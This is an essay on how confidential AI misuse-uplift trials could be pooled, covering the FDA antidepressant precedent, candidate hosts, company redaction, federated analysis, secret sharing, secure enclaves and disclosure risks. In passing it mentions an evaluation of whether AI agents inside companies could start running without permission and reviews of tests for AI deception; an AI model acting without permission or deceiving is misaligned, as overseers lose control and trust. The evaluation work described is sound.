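The 372 trials, most of them unpublished, had 99,231 participants. Overall, the drugs did not increase suicidal thoughts or behaviour (odds ratio 0.85, interval 0.71 to 1.02). But among people with psychiatric conditions, the odds ratio fell with age, from 1.62 (0.97 to 2.71) for those under 25 to 0.79 for those aged 25 to 64 and 0.37 for older people. One outside team had earlier worked from published reports and had no information on side effects for 58% of the eligible patients. Another had used a British regulator's reviews of company data but could not divide the patients by age. Dividing them required individual records, and an uplift analysis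 would need such records too if it had to separate beginners from experienced people.

Stone and colleagues compared people only with others in the same trial. In outline, the model is

ln[*p* / (1 − *p*)] = α*ⱼ* + β × drug

where *p* is a person's chance of an event, α*ⱼ* sets the baseline for trial *j*, and β is the shared effect of the drug. Their published counts show why this matters. Events occurred in 50 of 9,919 people on paroxetine and 29 of 6,972 on placebo. Adding up the trials like this gives an odds ratio of 1.21, but the analysis that kept them separate gives 0.93. Such a reversal can happen when the trials with more events also put a larger share of their participants on the drug. Uplift trials have uneven arms too, so a third party that published only total successes with and without AI could get the direction of the effect wrong.

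The FDA had several advantages. It could check the submissions against its own legally required records, which covered virtually every trial, and the companies depended on it for approval of their products. The trials all compared a drug with placebo, and the agency's staff already knew many of them. Two FDA teams analysed the data by somewhat different methods and reached substantially the same results. The agency then presented the findings to its advisers at a meeting with two hours set aside for public statements.

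The work still took two years. The FDA issued its first instructions for preparing the data in November 2004 and revised them three times. The first datasets arrived in September 2005 and the last corrections a year later. GlaxoSmithKline submitted its depression data for one drug on five dates.

The precedent shows that a public body can collect confidential records from competing companies and publish a detailed pooled result. It is weaker evidence on whether uplift trials are similar enough to pool. The FDA could drop small trials without losing much, but a minimum of 20 people per arm would exclude the Los Alamos pilot, Anthropic's 2025 trial of Claude Opus 4 and Reflection's trial of Beam. A third party pooling uplift trials should therefore not copy that rule.

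### A procedure for uplift trials

Before pooling any data, the third party, or host, would have every data holder sign an agreement. The agreement should state who may see the records, what the host may use them for, when the host must delete them, and what the host will publish regardless of the result. It should also set a deadline for withdrawing that falls before any holder learns the pooled result.

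The agreement must also comply with the law. Participants' consent forms might not allow a team to share their records, and data protection law may still apply after names are removed. Competitors that exchange commercially sensitive information can break competition law, so each company should send its records to the host, not to other companies. If the host is a government body, its lawyers should establish in advance which freedom-of-information exemptions apply.

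Each holder then lists every trial it has run, including those it wants to exclude, and converts its records to a common codebook. A short one might be enough:

| Field | Permitted entries |
|---|---|
| Trial and participant | Random numbers |
| Arm | AI or control |
| Comparator | Internet alone, older AI model, rival AI model, other |
| Safeguards | On, partly on, off |
| Main outcome | Whole task completed (yes or no); score, with the lowest and highest possible |
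| Milestone | Easier stage reached (yes or no) |
| Status | Finished, dropped out, or excluded, with the reason |
| Experience | None, some relevant courses, degree, doctorate |
| Overlap | Number of any other trial that includes the same person |

The FDA's repeated revisions suggest testing the codebook on invented records first, so that holders find ambiguous phrases such as "some relevant courses" before they convert hundreds of real records.

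Experts with the necessary clearance would code the tasks, on the holder's premises if the protocols can't leave. They should see the protocols but not the results, while the statisticians see the results and the codes but not the protocols. This keeps the coding unbiased and limits how many people know both what a task was and how much the AI helped. If the experts can't agree on a task, the host should mark it as unclassified, as the FDA's raters did with unclear events.

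The host would fix the analysis plan before it receives any data. The plan should specify the main outcome, the effect measure, the statistical model, and how to treat dropouts, different comparators and trials with no successes. Each holder will already know its own results, so it will have a reason to favour rules that suit its trial. Holders could comment on the plan, but the host should write and publish it.

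There are two ways to do the analysis. Holders can send their records to the host, which makes it easy to fit one model to everyone and to find errors. Or the host's analysts can visit each holder, reduce each trial to an effect size and standard error using the same code, and take away only those figures. On-site analysis exposes less data, but it makes unplanned checks slow, because each one requires another round of visits. (Cryptographic methods can replace some of the visits.)

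Before publication, reviewers would check whether the release reveals anything dangerous, or too much about one company or participant. They should work to written criteria and a deadline. The size of the uplift should not be a reason to object, since that would recreate the bias pooling was supposed to remove. A reviewer who finds a problem should first try making the description less specific, and cut a number only if that fails.

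The published result should give the pooled estimate, its interval, the prediction interval if there are enough trials, and the numbers of trials and participants for each task code. It should also account for every trial on the original lists, as the FDA's did. For example, a host might report that five holders listed 14 trials and that it pooled eight of them, after removing two duplicates, three trials that compared one AI with another, and one trial whose holder withdrew before the deadline.

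Much of this work is necessary only because each team designed its own trial. METR's post on the Hong trial suggests that AI companies could pay jointly for trials, or that safety institutes could run them. Since most of the cost is fixed, adding another model would be fairly easy. Four separate trials with 40 people per arm need 320 participants, but one trial of four models with a shared control arm needs 200, and it would use the same tasks, scoring and recruitment for every model. But the companies would have to agree on the task, and a joint trial can't recover what earlier trials found.

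### Who could host the analysis

The UK AI Security Institute is probably the best qualified candidate. It is part of a government department, tests models before release, and lists human uplift studies among its methods. But the government set it up without legal powers to demand data, so it relies on voluntary agreements with developers. UK freedom-of-information law gives the data some protection from disclosure, with exemptions for information given in confidence and for national security.

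The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), in the US Commerce Department, has a similar role and also works through voluntary agreements with developers. It is a crime for federal employees to disclose trade secrets without authorization, which may reassure companies.

Governments also formed an international network of institutes in 2024, with ten founding members, and its members have tested models jointly. The network is a forum with no obvious legal capacity to hold records or sign contracts, so one member would have to act as host. The network could usefully agree on the codebook, so that institutes in several countries could collect compatible data even if none of them may send records abroad.

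The EU AI Office has the strongest formal powers. Under Article 91 of the AI Act, the European Commission can demand information it needs to check whether a provider of general-purpose AI models complies with the Act. Article 92 lets it evaluate models itself, and under the Act's timetable it has been able to fine providers since August 2026. These powers apply to companies that put models on the EU market, which leaves out a university or nonprofit that ran a trial. They also exist to enforce the Act, so a company might argue that they don't cover pooling old trials for research.

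In 2025, the Frontier Model Forum's member companies signed an agreement to share information about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities of frontier AI. Uplift results seem to fit the last category. However, the members fund the Forum, so outsiders would have good reason to doubt a reassuring result from it. The agreement also doesn't cover trials by non-members.

As of early December 2026, none of these bodies appears to have announced a pooled analysis of uplift trials.

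### Evaluators inside the companies

Since autumn 2026, some outside evaluators have worked inside AI companies. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get the same kind of access as an employee, including to safety information that Anthropic can't publish. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR staff work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. Anthropic also works with the consultancy Accenture and with SecureBio. SecureBio helped run the Zhang trial, so it has more experience of uplift trials than most evaluators.

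OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* followed in November with agreements covering METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These evaluators study the models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal tests for behaviour such as deception. None of the announced projects is a pooled uplift analysis, but a visiting statistician would need this kind of on-site access to do one.

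The access may turn out narrower than it sounds. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that OpenAI's programme looked much more restrictive than the "employee level" access its chief executive had promised. In early December Apollo's head of research complained that OpenAI had reduced the project to "one part of one model's training". Faisal's *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (2026) reported that OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation. The public heard about the dispute early, and Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) shows that Apollo had secured the right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. A host should insist on the same right, and should list the trials and data fields in the contract to leave less open to interpretation.

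A closer model for pooling is METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR confidential information. METR examined whether AI agents inside the companies could start running without permission. It wrote a private report for each company, asked which confidential details it could disclose, and then wrote a public report that no company had the right to veto. This shows that competing developers will give sensitive material to the same outside body, at least for a pilot. But METR made a judgement about risk and did not combine effect sizes, and it tried to avoid inviting comparisons between the companies.

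### What companies could hold back

Before approving the use of its confidential information, any of the four companies could have left METR's pilot without the public knowing. In a meta-analysis, a silent exit would bias the result. Suppose four companies contribute one trial each, the true average ratio is 1.5, and the estimates vary around it with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, from both chance and real differences. If the company with the highest estimate always leaves, the remaining three will average about 1.26.

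An early withdrawal deadline partly solves this problem because nobody can leave after seeing the pooled result, but a company could still decline to join because of what its own trial found. The host can at least name or count the companies that declined, so that readers can estimate how much the missing trials might change the average. Funders could require the trials they pay for to take part. Only a legal duty like the one behind the FDA's records would come close to guaranteeing that every trial is included.

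A company's right to redact an evaluator's report is a separate difficulty. Anthropic let METR publish the main conclusions of *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) but redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to protect information that could help other AI developers, which is a commercial reason. METR had the right to say that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on that material, and it described the important redactions.

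Companies can redact a lot from a pooled report if they do so after the analysis, because readers can use a pooled ratio without knowing a company's protocol or the name of its model. The agreement should therefore let companies redact descriptions, but never the pooled estimate, its interval or the account of excluded trials. The host should also report every redaction. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR mentioned redactions only when it considered them highly relevant to its conclusions, and acknowledged that this judgment was subjective.

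### Government secrecy and conflicts of interest

A government host might classify an alarming result, and an order from a security agency may override a promise to publish. Agreeing on the form of the release beforehand would help, since officials could confirm before anyone knows the result that a ratio, an interval and a few broad task codes are safe to publish. A fixed publication date would make interference visible. But publishing nothing on that date would suggest high uplift, so officials who might want a delay should have it written into the plan as a routine option that is also used for reassuring results. Countries that don't trust each other's governments may prefer a nonprofit host.

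Nonprofits also have ties to AI companies. METR is funded by donations, but AI companies have given it access to models and free use of them. In the *Frontier Risk Report*, METR disclosed that its need for good relations with companies affected its decisions. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to its main assessment. Under Anthropic's criteria, evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. OpenAI's arrangements include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

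The field is also small, so analysts may have connections to the trials they pool. A SecureBio analyst might have to code the Zhang trial, and someone at METR helped run the Hong trial. METR and SecureBio staff also helped write STREAM. Excluding everyone with a connection could leave nobody who understands the tasks. It would be more practical to bar analysts only from trials they worked on, and to have two separate teams analyse the same data using the same plan. A biased analyst also has fewer choices to exploit when following a fixed plan than when making a general judgement about risk.

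Public agencies aren't neutral either. In 1991 most of the FDA's advisers found no clear evidence that the antidepressant Prozac increased suicidal thoughts or behaviour in adults, and the agency went on to approve many similar drugs. It therefore had earlier decisions to defend when it pooled the trials, but it still reported the increase in young people. This shows that a host with a stake in the result can report an unwelcome finding, though having two teams and a public meeting probably helped.

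### Theft

A host that collected every protocol would be an obvious target. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year. In March, attackers stole a key for using public AI models and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed METR's systems and tried to get internal data through an access point that METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security.

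Good internal rules reduce the danger. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to restricted within the organization. For pooling, it is safer never to gather the protocols in one place. If experts code each task where its protocol is already held, the host needs only trial arms, outcomes, background characteristics and general task codes. Anyone who stole these data would learn something about participants and about which models help most, but not how to carry out any task. The visiting experts would still know the protocols, which is a reason to use few of them.

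### Results that outsiders can't check

*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra 2026) argues that nobody can develop safety standards while relying on opaque judgement. Cotra's main concern is the risk of losing control of AI, where there are no settled methods and companies rarely make claims precise enough to verify. Pooling uplift trials is less exposed to this criticism, because the methods are standard and the result is a number calculated with a known formula. Judgement is still needed to code the tasks and decide which trials to exclude.

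Outsiders could check a good deal without seeing the confidential records. The host can publish its code with an invented dataset, so that anyone can run the analysis and look for mistakes. It can also include trials with public data, such as the Hong trial, and report the effect size and standard error it calculated for each, so that readers can compare those figures with their own. An error in a public trial would be a reason to doubt the host's handling of the confidential ones.

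This doesn't reveal whether a company supplied false records, or whether the experts coded a secret task badly. To find out, someone independent of the host has to check the sources. A second institute could recode a random sample of the tasks and compare a sample of the records with the original laboratory notes or score sheets. The host could also keep a sealed copy of the final dataset for a later audit. That conflicts with a promise to delete the data, so the agreement should specify who keeps the copy and for how long.

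## Analysing participant data without sharing it

Teams can also pool their trials without giving a host readable records. Each team either analyses its data on its own computers and shares only the results, or sends the data in a form that nobody else can read.

### Sending an estimate and a standard error

The simplest method is a two-stage analysis of individual participant data (IPD). It needs no special software, because each team can run the pooler's script on its own records and send back only an effect size and a standard error. A one-stage analysis instead fits a single model to all the records, which normally means collecting them in one place.

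One-stage and two-stage analyses usually agree closely. Riley, Ensor and colleagues (2023), in *Two-stage or not two-stage?*, examined the published comparisons and concluded that two stages will often be enough. When the results differ, the reason is often something other than the number of stages. In a review of 25 vitamin D trials, the one-stage odds ratio was 0.88 and the two-stage one was 0.80, but the analysts had estimated τ² differently in each. With the same τ² in both, the results were practically identical.

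The exception is when most of the trials are small, which Riley and colleagues define as fewer than 20 to 30 people per arm, or fewer than about ten events in an arm. Many misuse trials fit this description. The second stage uses the inverse-variance method, whose approximations fail when successes are few. In their example of seven trials, most with few events, the two-stage odds ratio was 1.31 (0.33 to 5.16) with a between-trial variance (τ²) of 0, while the one-stage odds ratio was 1.91 (0.36 to 10.15) with a τ² of 0.57.

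Three invented trials show where the difference comes from:

| Trial | AI arm | Control arm | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 4 of 30 | 1 of 30 | 4.5 |
| E | 7 of 30 | 3 of 30 | 2.7 |
| F | 2 of 30 | 0 of 30 | Undefined; 5.4 after adding 0.5 to each count |

If all three trials share one true odds ratio, the two-stage estimate is 3.4 (1.1 to 10.6). A one-stage logistic regression with a separate baseline for each trial needs no correction for the zero and gives 3.8 (1.2 to 12.4). This second estimate isn't exactly right either, because logistic regression overestimates odds ratios when successes are rare, unless the analyst applies a further correction.

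The pooler can fit the one-stage model here without participants' records if each team sends counts instead of an estimate. When the model uses only the trial and the arm, the four counts from each trial contain all the information it needs. Splitting participants into the codebook's four levels of experience would raise this to 16 counts per trial, some of them small enough to identify people. Counts become impractical for models that use age, exact scores or several characteristics at once.

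The script should also estimate, within each trial, how the effect of AI changes with experience. Pooling these estimates in a second stage avoids relying on differences between trials, which randomization doesn't protect from confounding. One widely cited simulation found that one-stage models estimate such interactions more precisely, but Riley and colleagues point out that the one-stage model did better only because it also used those differences.

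The main inconvenience is that the pooler has to plan the whole analysis in advance, as *Federated Time‐to‐Event Data Analysis Using Piecewise Exponential Regression in DataSHIELD* notes. If the first results raise a new question, the pooler has to write another script and ask every team to run it.

### Federated regression

Federated regression automates those repeated requests. A central computer sends the model's current coefficients to every site. Each site compares the model's predictions with its own records and returns two summaries. The central computer uses these summaries to improve the coefficients, and the process repeats until the coefficients stop changing.

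For a yes/no outcome, let *x*ᵢ be the list of predictors for person *i* (trial, arm, experience), *y*ᵢ the outcome (1 or 0) and *p*ᵢ the chance of success that the current model gives that person. Site *k* computes

*U*ₖ = Σ *x*ᵢ(*y*ᵢ − *p*ᵢ)

*I*ₖ = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)*x*ᵢ*x*ᵢᵀ

The first is the score vector, which measures how far the predictions are off and in which direction. The second is the information matrix, which measures how precisely the site's data determine each coefficient. The centre adds them up over the sites and updates the coefficients:

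β(new) = β(old) + (Σ*I*ₖ)⁻¹ Σ*U*ₖ

In the earlier example of trials D, E and F, every coefficient starts at zero, so the model gives everyone a 50% chance of success and predicts 15 successes in each AI arm. Trial D's AI arm had 4, so its site returns −11 for the AI coefficient. The other two sites return −8 and −13. The centre's estimate of the log odds ratio rises from 0 to 0.40, 0.88 and 1.23, then settles at 1.33. This is an odds ratio of 3.8, the same as a one-stage analysis of the pooled records gives.

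The best-known software for this is DataSHIELD, an open-source project that began in 2009. *Data harmonization and federated analysis of population-based studies* describes the same exchange of score vectors and information matrices in a European project. Avraam, Wilson and colleagues (2025) report in *DataSHIELD* that the result is in most cases mathematically identical to pooling the data first. Many health projects have used it, including *Associations of Maternal Educational Level, Proximity to Green Space During Pregnancy*, which ran both one-stage and two-stage analyses of children's body mass index across several cohorts. DataSHIELD could not fit mixed-effects models at the time, which are the usual way to let effects vary between trials in a one-stage analysis. Anyone planning to pool uplift trials this way would need to check whether the current version can.

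DataSHIELD accepts only commands from an approved list and doesn't return anyone's predicted value or residual. By default, it also blocks tables with fewer than three people in a cell and models with more coefficients than a third of the number of participants. Both rules would affect small uplift trials. In the Los Alamos pilot, three of five people succeeded on the first attempt with AI and one of five without, so DataSHIELD would block the table. It would also block a model with a baseline, an AI effect, an experience effect and their interaction, which has four coefficients for ten people. Sites can relax these limits, but they would have to agree to do so.

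Federated regression keeps the individual records at the site, but it doesn't reliably hide the trial's result from whoever runs the centre. Anyone who knows that trial D had 30 people in its AI arm can work out from the −11 that 4 of them succeeded.

### Secret sharing

Secret sharing can also hide each trial's result. Suppose the teams behind D, E and F want to know their total number of successes with AI, but none will tell the others its number. They work with remainders after division by 100, which still gives the correct total because it can't exceed 90. Each team splits its number into three shares by drawing two at random from 0 to 99, then choosing the third so that the sum of all three leaves the team's number as the remainder when divided by 100.

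| | Goes to team D | Goes to team E | Goes to team F | Sum of shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team D's secret, 4 | 61 | 85 | 58 | 204 |
| Team E's secret, 7 | 23 | 90 | 94 | 207 |
| Team F's secret, 2 | 77 | 40 | 85 | 202 |
| Column total (remainder) | 61 | 15 | 37 | 113 |

Each team keeps one of its own shares and sends one to each of the other two teams. It then adds the three shares it now holds, divides the sum by 100 and publishes the remainder. The three published numbers are 61, 15 and 37, which sum to 113. Dividing 113 by 100 leaves 13, the correct total. The shares each team receives are random numbers, so it can learn nothing from them beyond what the total implies.

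The total itself reveals some information. Team D can subtract its own 4 and learn that the other two teams had 9 between them. If teams D and E share their numbers, they can work out that team F had 2. No cryptography can prevent this, because it follows from the total and the numbers they already have. With only two teams, each would learn the other's number.

A total of 13 successes isn't a meta-analysis, and adding up arms across trials can even reverse an effect, as in the FDA's paroxetine data. But the teams can share other quantities in the same way. With *Y* for a trial's effect size and *w* for its weight, they need Σ*w* and Σ*wY* for the pooled estimate, and two further sums, Σ*wY*² and Σ*w*², for the heterogeneity, because

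*Q* = Σ*wY*² − (Σ*wY*)²/Σ*w*

For the invented trials A, B and C introduced at the start, the first three sums are 28.971, 14.677 and 7.825. They give the same pooled risk ratio of 1.66 and *Q* of 0.39 as before, without revealing any single trial's ratio. Decimals must first be multiplied by a large round number, and the divisor must be larger too. If τ² is above zero, a second round with adjusted weights gives the random-effects estimate. For sparse trials, teams could instead share their score vectors and information matrices in each round of a federated regression.

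If the separate estimates are hidden, the pooler can't draw the usual chart of each trial's estimate and interval, spot outliers, or see how the result changes when one trial is left out. Grouping trials by task code is also harder, because the result for a group with only one trial would reveal that trial's estimate.

In 2008, Danish farmers and a sugar company used a method related to secret sharing to set a market price for production contracts without revealing individual bids. Secret sharing is therefore practical, though no team appears to have used it to pool uplift trials.

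### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave uses special hardware to protect data while a computer processes it. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) explains how this works. The manufacturer builds secret numbers into each chip. When the enclave starts, the chip creates a temporary key and encrypts everything in the enclave's memory, so even the company that owns the machine can't read it. The chip also signs a hash of the running software. Before sending any data, each data holder can check that this hash matches the hash of the program it approved.

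To pool uplift trials, the teams would first agree on an analysis script, which results to release, and who should receive them. Each team would then check the enclave and upload its encrypted records. The enclave would run the script, send the results to the recipients, and shut down. Because the enclave holds all the records together, the script can fit any one-stage model, including those that federated software doesn't support.

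An enclave can still leak participant data. According to Trask and colleagues, the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer would have to collude to break the hardware guarantee, but a flaw anywhere in the software could also expose the data. Researchers have found ways to extract data from earlier enclaves. The protection depends just as much on the program the teams approve, because an enclave will run an approved script even if it prints every record.

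The nonprofit OpenMined has tested enclaves with AI developers and government institutes. *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes its 2024 pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute. GPT-2, which anyone can download, stood in for the secret model, and five rows of a public biology dataset stood in for the secret test. With everyone on one call, agreeing on the computation and running it took 28 minutes, of which moving the data, running the test and returning the results took just over one. OpenMined acknowledges in *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* that the pilot did not protect any confidential assets.

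In a second pilot, outside evaluators tested one of Google's proprietary models, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, on questions that Google could not see. Isaac, Messing and Lum announced the pilot in August 2026 in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*. AVERI, a nonprofit that works on auditing AI, ran one test with questions about weapons, cyberattacks and other hazards, drawn from the reserve of a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute ran another with its own prompts on harmful content in a local context.

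This is the closest precedent for hiding dangerous tasks, but AVERI still had to trust Google. Google owned the model and the cloud, and its services signed and verified the report on what the enclave was running. Some of the code that ran the model was proprietary, so AVERI could not inspect all of it. AVERI knowingly accepted this.

A pooled analysis would avoid the worst of these problems. The script would be short, use public statistical software, and be readable in full by every team. Analysing a few hundred participant records doesn't require a specialized AI chip, and the teams could choose a cloud provider that has no trial in the pool. They would still have to negotiate legal agreements and review the code, which Trask and colleagues say is now the main bottleneck, and each additional team would have to approve both.

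NIST, the US standards agency, is also working with OpenMined on evaluations that protect the assets of both developers and data owners. It intends the work to inform voluntary standards.

### Tasks, transcripts and findings

Most privacy tools of this kind were developed for medical records, where the sensitive part is the information in each row about a person. The most hazardous parts of an uplift trial are its protocol and transcripts, which aren't in the participant records.

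| Method | What leaves each team | Who can learn one trial's result |
|---|---|---|
| Two-stage analysis | An estimate and a standard error, or counts | The pooler |
| Federated regression | Score vector and information matrix, every round | Often the centre |
| Secret sharing | Random-looking shares | Nobody, unless enough teams collude |
| Secure enclave | Encrypted records | Nobody, unless the approved script releases it |

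None of these methods makes an alarming pooled result safe to publish. Someone still has to decide what may come out at the end.

The teams must also agree on what each variable means. Suppose one team records a success when experts rate a written plan at least 6 out of 10, and another when a laboratory test confirms a product. Both enter a 1, so the regression will run without an error but average two different outcomes. To check whether the variables match, somebody has to know what both teams asked participants to do. Cleared experts would do this check when coding the tasks, and it is still needed even if the records are encrypted.

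Matching variables is hard even without secrecy. The medical device company Medtronic released its own trials of one spinal implant for reanalysis through a Yale programme discussed below. Although Medtronic had produced all the data, the files followed different formats and standards. Medtronic had to prepare them first, and outside researchers then had to recode some of the data. *Depression Mediates the Association Between Childhood Emotional Abuse and the Onset of* diabetes, a federated study of German cohorts, also required substantial work because measures and ages differed, and these differences made the results harder to interpret.

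An enclave might help with this step. The Gemini pilot showed that a large AI model can run inside one, so a model could in principle read two secret protocols there and release only a code from a fixed list, such as "physical, several steps". But a wrong code would be hard to notice if nobody could read both protocols. Experts with security clearance would have to check the model's codes on a good sample of tasks before anyone relied on it.

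Free text raises a similar difficulty because regression needs numbers, so teams have to score attack plans and chat logs first. If each team uses its own graders, some panels will be more lenient than others. Suppose the AI arm averages 0.6 and the control arm 0.3, a ratio of 2. A panel that adds 0.1 to every score would get 0.7 and 0.4, a ratio of 1.75. Having every panel also grade the same harmless sample plans would reveal differences in leniency. Someone still has to read the dangerous material. In the Gemini pilot, AVERI's own staff decrypted and graded the model's answers.

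Teams could instead have an AI model grade the transcripts, using the same model and instructions at every site. The model should be an open-weight one running on the team's own computers, or one running inside an enclave, because sending the transcripts to an ordinary commercial service would give its operator the private material.

### Consent and data that nobody else can see

Leaving records in place may avoid legal rules on transferring them, but it doesn't settle whether participants agreed to the new analysis. A consent form that covers "this study only" is a problem even for a federated analysis. Running a script on one's own data and releasing two numbers is probably the easiest case to defend, though an ethics board may still want to review it. New trials can avoid the question by asking participants for permission at the start. *Overview and experience of the YODA Project with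 clinical trial data sharing* (Ross, Waldstreicher and colleagues, 2018) points to public templates for consent forms that allow sharing with outside researchers.

Quality checks suffer more, because DataSHIELD prohibits scatter plots and searches for extreme values, which could expose individuals. *Meta‐analysis of Gaussian individual patient data* notes that being able to check the data is one of the main attractions of IPD. Without those checks, a misplaced decimal point that a reviewer would see at once in a spreadsheet can go unnoticed. *dsSynthetic* adds that analysts find it harder to write and debug code for data they can't look at. Artificial datasets with the same structure let them test the code before running it on the real records.

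The teams can do many of the missing checks themselves. The script could report how many people are in each arm, how many outcomes are missing, whether every score is within the permitted range, and whether any participant number appears twice. It should also reproduce a result the team has already published. For example, if running the script on the Hong trial's records doesn't give the published success counts, something is wrong with the data, the script or the paper. For trials that have published nothing, only an audit of the original score sheets could provide a similar check.

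### Dishonest inputs

A team could also enter false numbers deliberately. Privacy tools don't prevent this, and some make it harder to detect. An enclave can prove which program ran, but not that the records are true. With secret sharing, team E could enter 0 instead of 7, and everyone would accept a total of 6.

A falsely small standard error does even more damage than a false effect. In the example of trials A, B and C, if trial B's team reports a ratio of 1.0 with a standard error of 0.1, instead of 1.8 with 0.35, the trial's weight rises from 8 to 100 and the pooled ratio falls from 1.66 to 1.09. A pooler who could see the submission would probably question it, because with 60 people per arm a standard error that small requires about 46 successes in each arm, far more than in the other trials, but under secret sharing nobody would see it. A team can prove cryptographically that a hidden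 number lies within an agreed range, which would limit the damage but would not expose a false number within that range.

Another weakness of the simple form of secret sharing is that the last team to publish its column total can work out the answer before anyone else, and can refuse to publish if it dislikes the result. To discourage this, each team could first publish a hash of its column total mixed with a long random string. A team could still withdraw, but it could not change its total after seeing the others'.

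The same technique can stop teams from changing their records after hearing what others found. If every team registers a hash of its final dataset before pooling begins, an enclave can reject any file that doesn't match. Data falsified before hashing would still pass, so the pool would also need random audits, or at least a contract with real penalties for false data.

### How often researchers get the data

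Medical researchers have been asking trial teams for individual participant data for decades, with discouraging results. *Exploring changes over time and characteristics associated with data retrieval* (Nevitt, Marson and colleagues, 2017) examined 760 meta-analyses that had identified their studies systematically. Only 25% obtained all the eligible data, and 43% obtained data for at least 80% of participants. About a third didn't report enough to tell. It found no good evidence that retrieval had improved over time. One group of epilepsy reviewers obtained 83% of the data before 2006 but only 65% in 2012–2015.

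Among meta-analyses with two to five eligible studies, 71% obtained all the participant data, but only 13% did among those with 11 to 15, roughly the number of misuse trials described here. The most common specific reasons for failure were that the reviewers couldn't reach the investigators, that the investigators refused, or that the data had been lost. Unreachable investigators and lost data should be rarer for uplift trials, which are recent and come from a few well-known organizations, but refusals could easily be more common. Offering credit seems to help, since meta-analyses that gave data holders authorship or membership of a named group had over three times the odds of obtaining at least 80% of the data. Credit is easy to offer a nonprofit or university team, though it might not persuade a company's lawyers.

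Starting to collect data early may matter too. *Data retrieval and harmonisation for individual participant data meta-analysis* reports that researchers sought data from 147 studies of a tropical disease and obtained it from 31, 27 of which were already on their platform when the analyses formally began. Public funding doesn't guarantee data sharing either. *Clinical trial data sharing* reports that 20 of 77 trials funded by one US health institute had shared their data, as had 4 of 77 funded by another.

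Companies that have promised to share data do better but still leave gaps. Hopkins, Modi and colleagues (2023), in *Heterogeneity and Utility of Pharmaceutical Company Sharing of Individual-Participant Data Packages*, requested data from 91 cancer drug trials that the companies had confirmed were eligible for sharing. They received data from 70, after a median of 123 days. Of those 70, 18 had some outcomes redacted and 20 lacked the full study report. In 11 of the 21 refusals, the company rejected the research plan without sending it to an independent panel. An uplift pool could avoid some of this by having the teams agree on which data fields to share and who will review requests before anyone asks for data.

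Clinical data platforms now handle many such requests. By October 2026, Vivli (2026), a nonprofit that lists more than 8,700 studies, had received 2,233 requests and approved 1,054. It had denied 281, and researchers had withdrawn 865, so many projects never get access to the data even where outright refusal is uncommon.

The Yale University Open Data Access (YODA) Project approved 90 of its first 100 requests for data from Johnson & Johnson's trials and rejected none. Nearly half of the requests were for meta-analyses. But researchers had to work inside a secure platform from which they could not download records, and they had trouble uploading data from other trials. Ross and colleagues report that some researchers had to rely on aggregate data instead. Uplift teams could face the same problem if each chooses its own secure system before they agree on how to pool their data.

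## What a released pooled result can still reveal

Secret sharing and secure enclaves protect data while teams pool it, but readers can sometimes work backwards from the published result to the data. *The UN Guide on Privacy-Enhancing Technologies for Official Statistics* (2023) calls protection of the data going in "input privacy" and protection of what comes out "output privacy". The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, warns in *What is secure-multiparty computation (SMPC) and what does it do?* that SMPC, which includes secret sharing, provides only input privacy.

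A released pooled result can expose a participant's score, one developer's result, or a finding that would help an attacker. Privacy tools can protect participants well and developers partly, but they do nothing to keep a dangerous finding from helping an attacker.

### Recovering one trial by subtraction

Suppose a host publishes a pooled ratio, then updates it after one more trial joins:

| | First release | After one trial joins |
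|---|---|---|
| Pooled ratio (95% interval) | 1.35 (0.99 to 1.84) | 1.57 (1.19 to 2.07) |
| Log ratio | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Total weight | 40 | 50 |
| Weight × log ratio | 12.0 | 22.5 |

Even if the host publishes only the first row, a reader can calculate the other rows from it. Under fixed-effect pooling, the last row is the weighted sum of all the trials' estimates. The new trial added 10.5 to that sum and 10 to the total weight. Dividing 10.5 by 10 gives the trial's log ratio, 1.05, which is a ratio of about 2.9. The trial's weight also gives its interval, 1.5 to 5.3. If a developer has just mentioned a new trial in a system card, readers will also guess whose result it is.

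Random-effects pooling makes the subtraction less exact, because a new trial can change τ² and with it every other trial's weight. This is weak protection, since many reports also include the fixed-effect result.

The same arithmetic works when a trial leaves the pool and across the rows of a table. *Magnitude tabular data*, a chapter of the *Handbook on Statistical Disclosure Control* by Hundepool, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues (2025), gives an example from business statistics. An agency hides one subsector's production but publishes the sector's total (56,600) and the figures for the other two subsectors (47,600 and 8,002), so the hidden figure must be 998. Similarly, a host that publishes an overall estimate and an estimate for computer-based trials reveals the estimate for physical ones, even if it leaves that row blank. To prevent this, the host would have to blank out a second row or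 drop the overall estimate.

### How many contributors are enough

With only two contributors, each can work out the other's result, as in the secret-sharing example, so statistical agencies usually require at least three. A larger minimum would protect against contributors who share their figures with each other, but *Magnitude tabular data* advises that setting one normally makes little sense, because an agency can't tell how many contributors might share.

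For uplift trials, the host should count organizations instead of trials, since a company that ran four trials knows all four results. It should also leave public trials out of the count, because anyone could subtract the public results from a pool of two public trials and one confidential trial to recover the confidential result. Public trials are still worth including because they let readers check the host's work, but the pool then also needs three confidential contributors.

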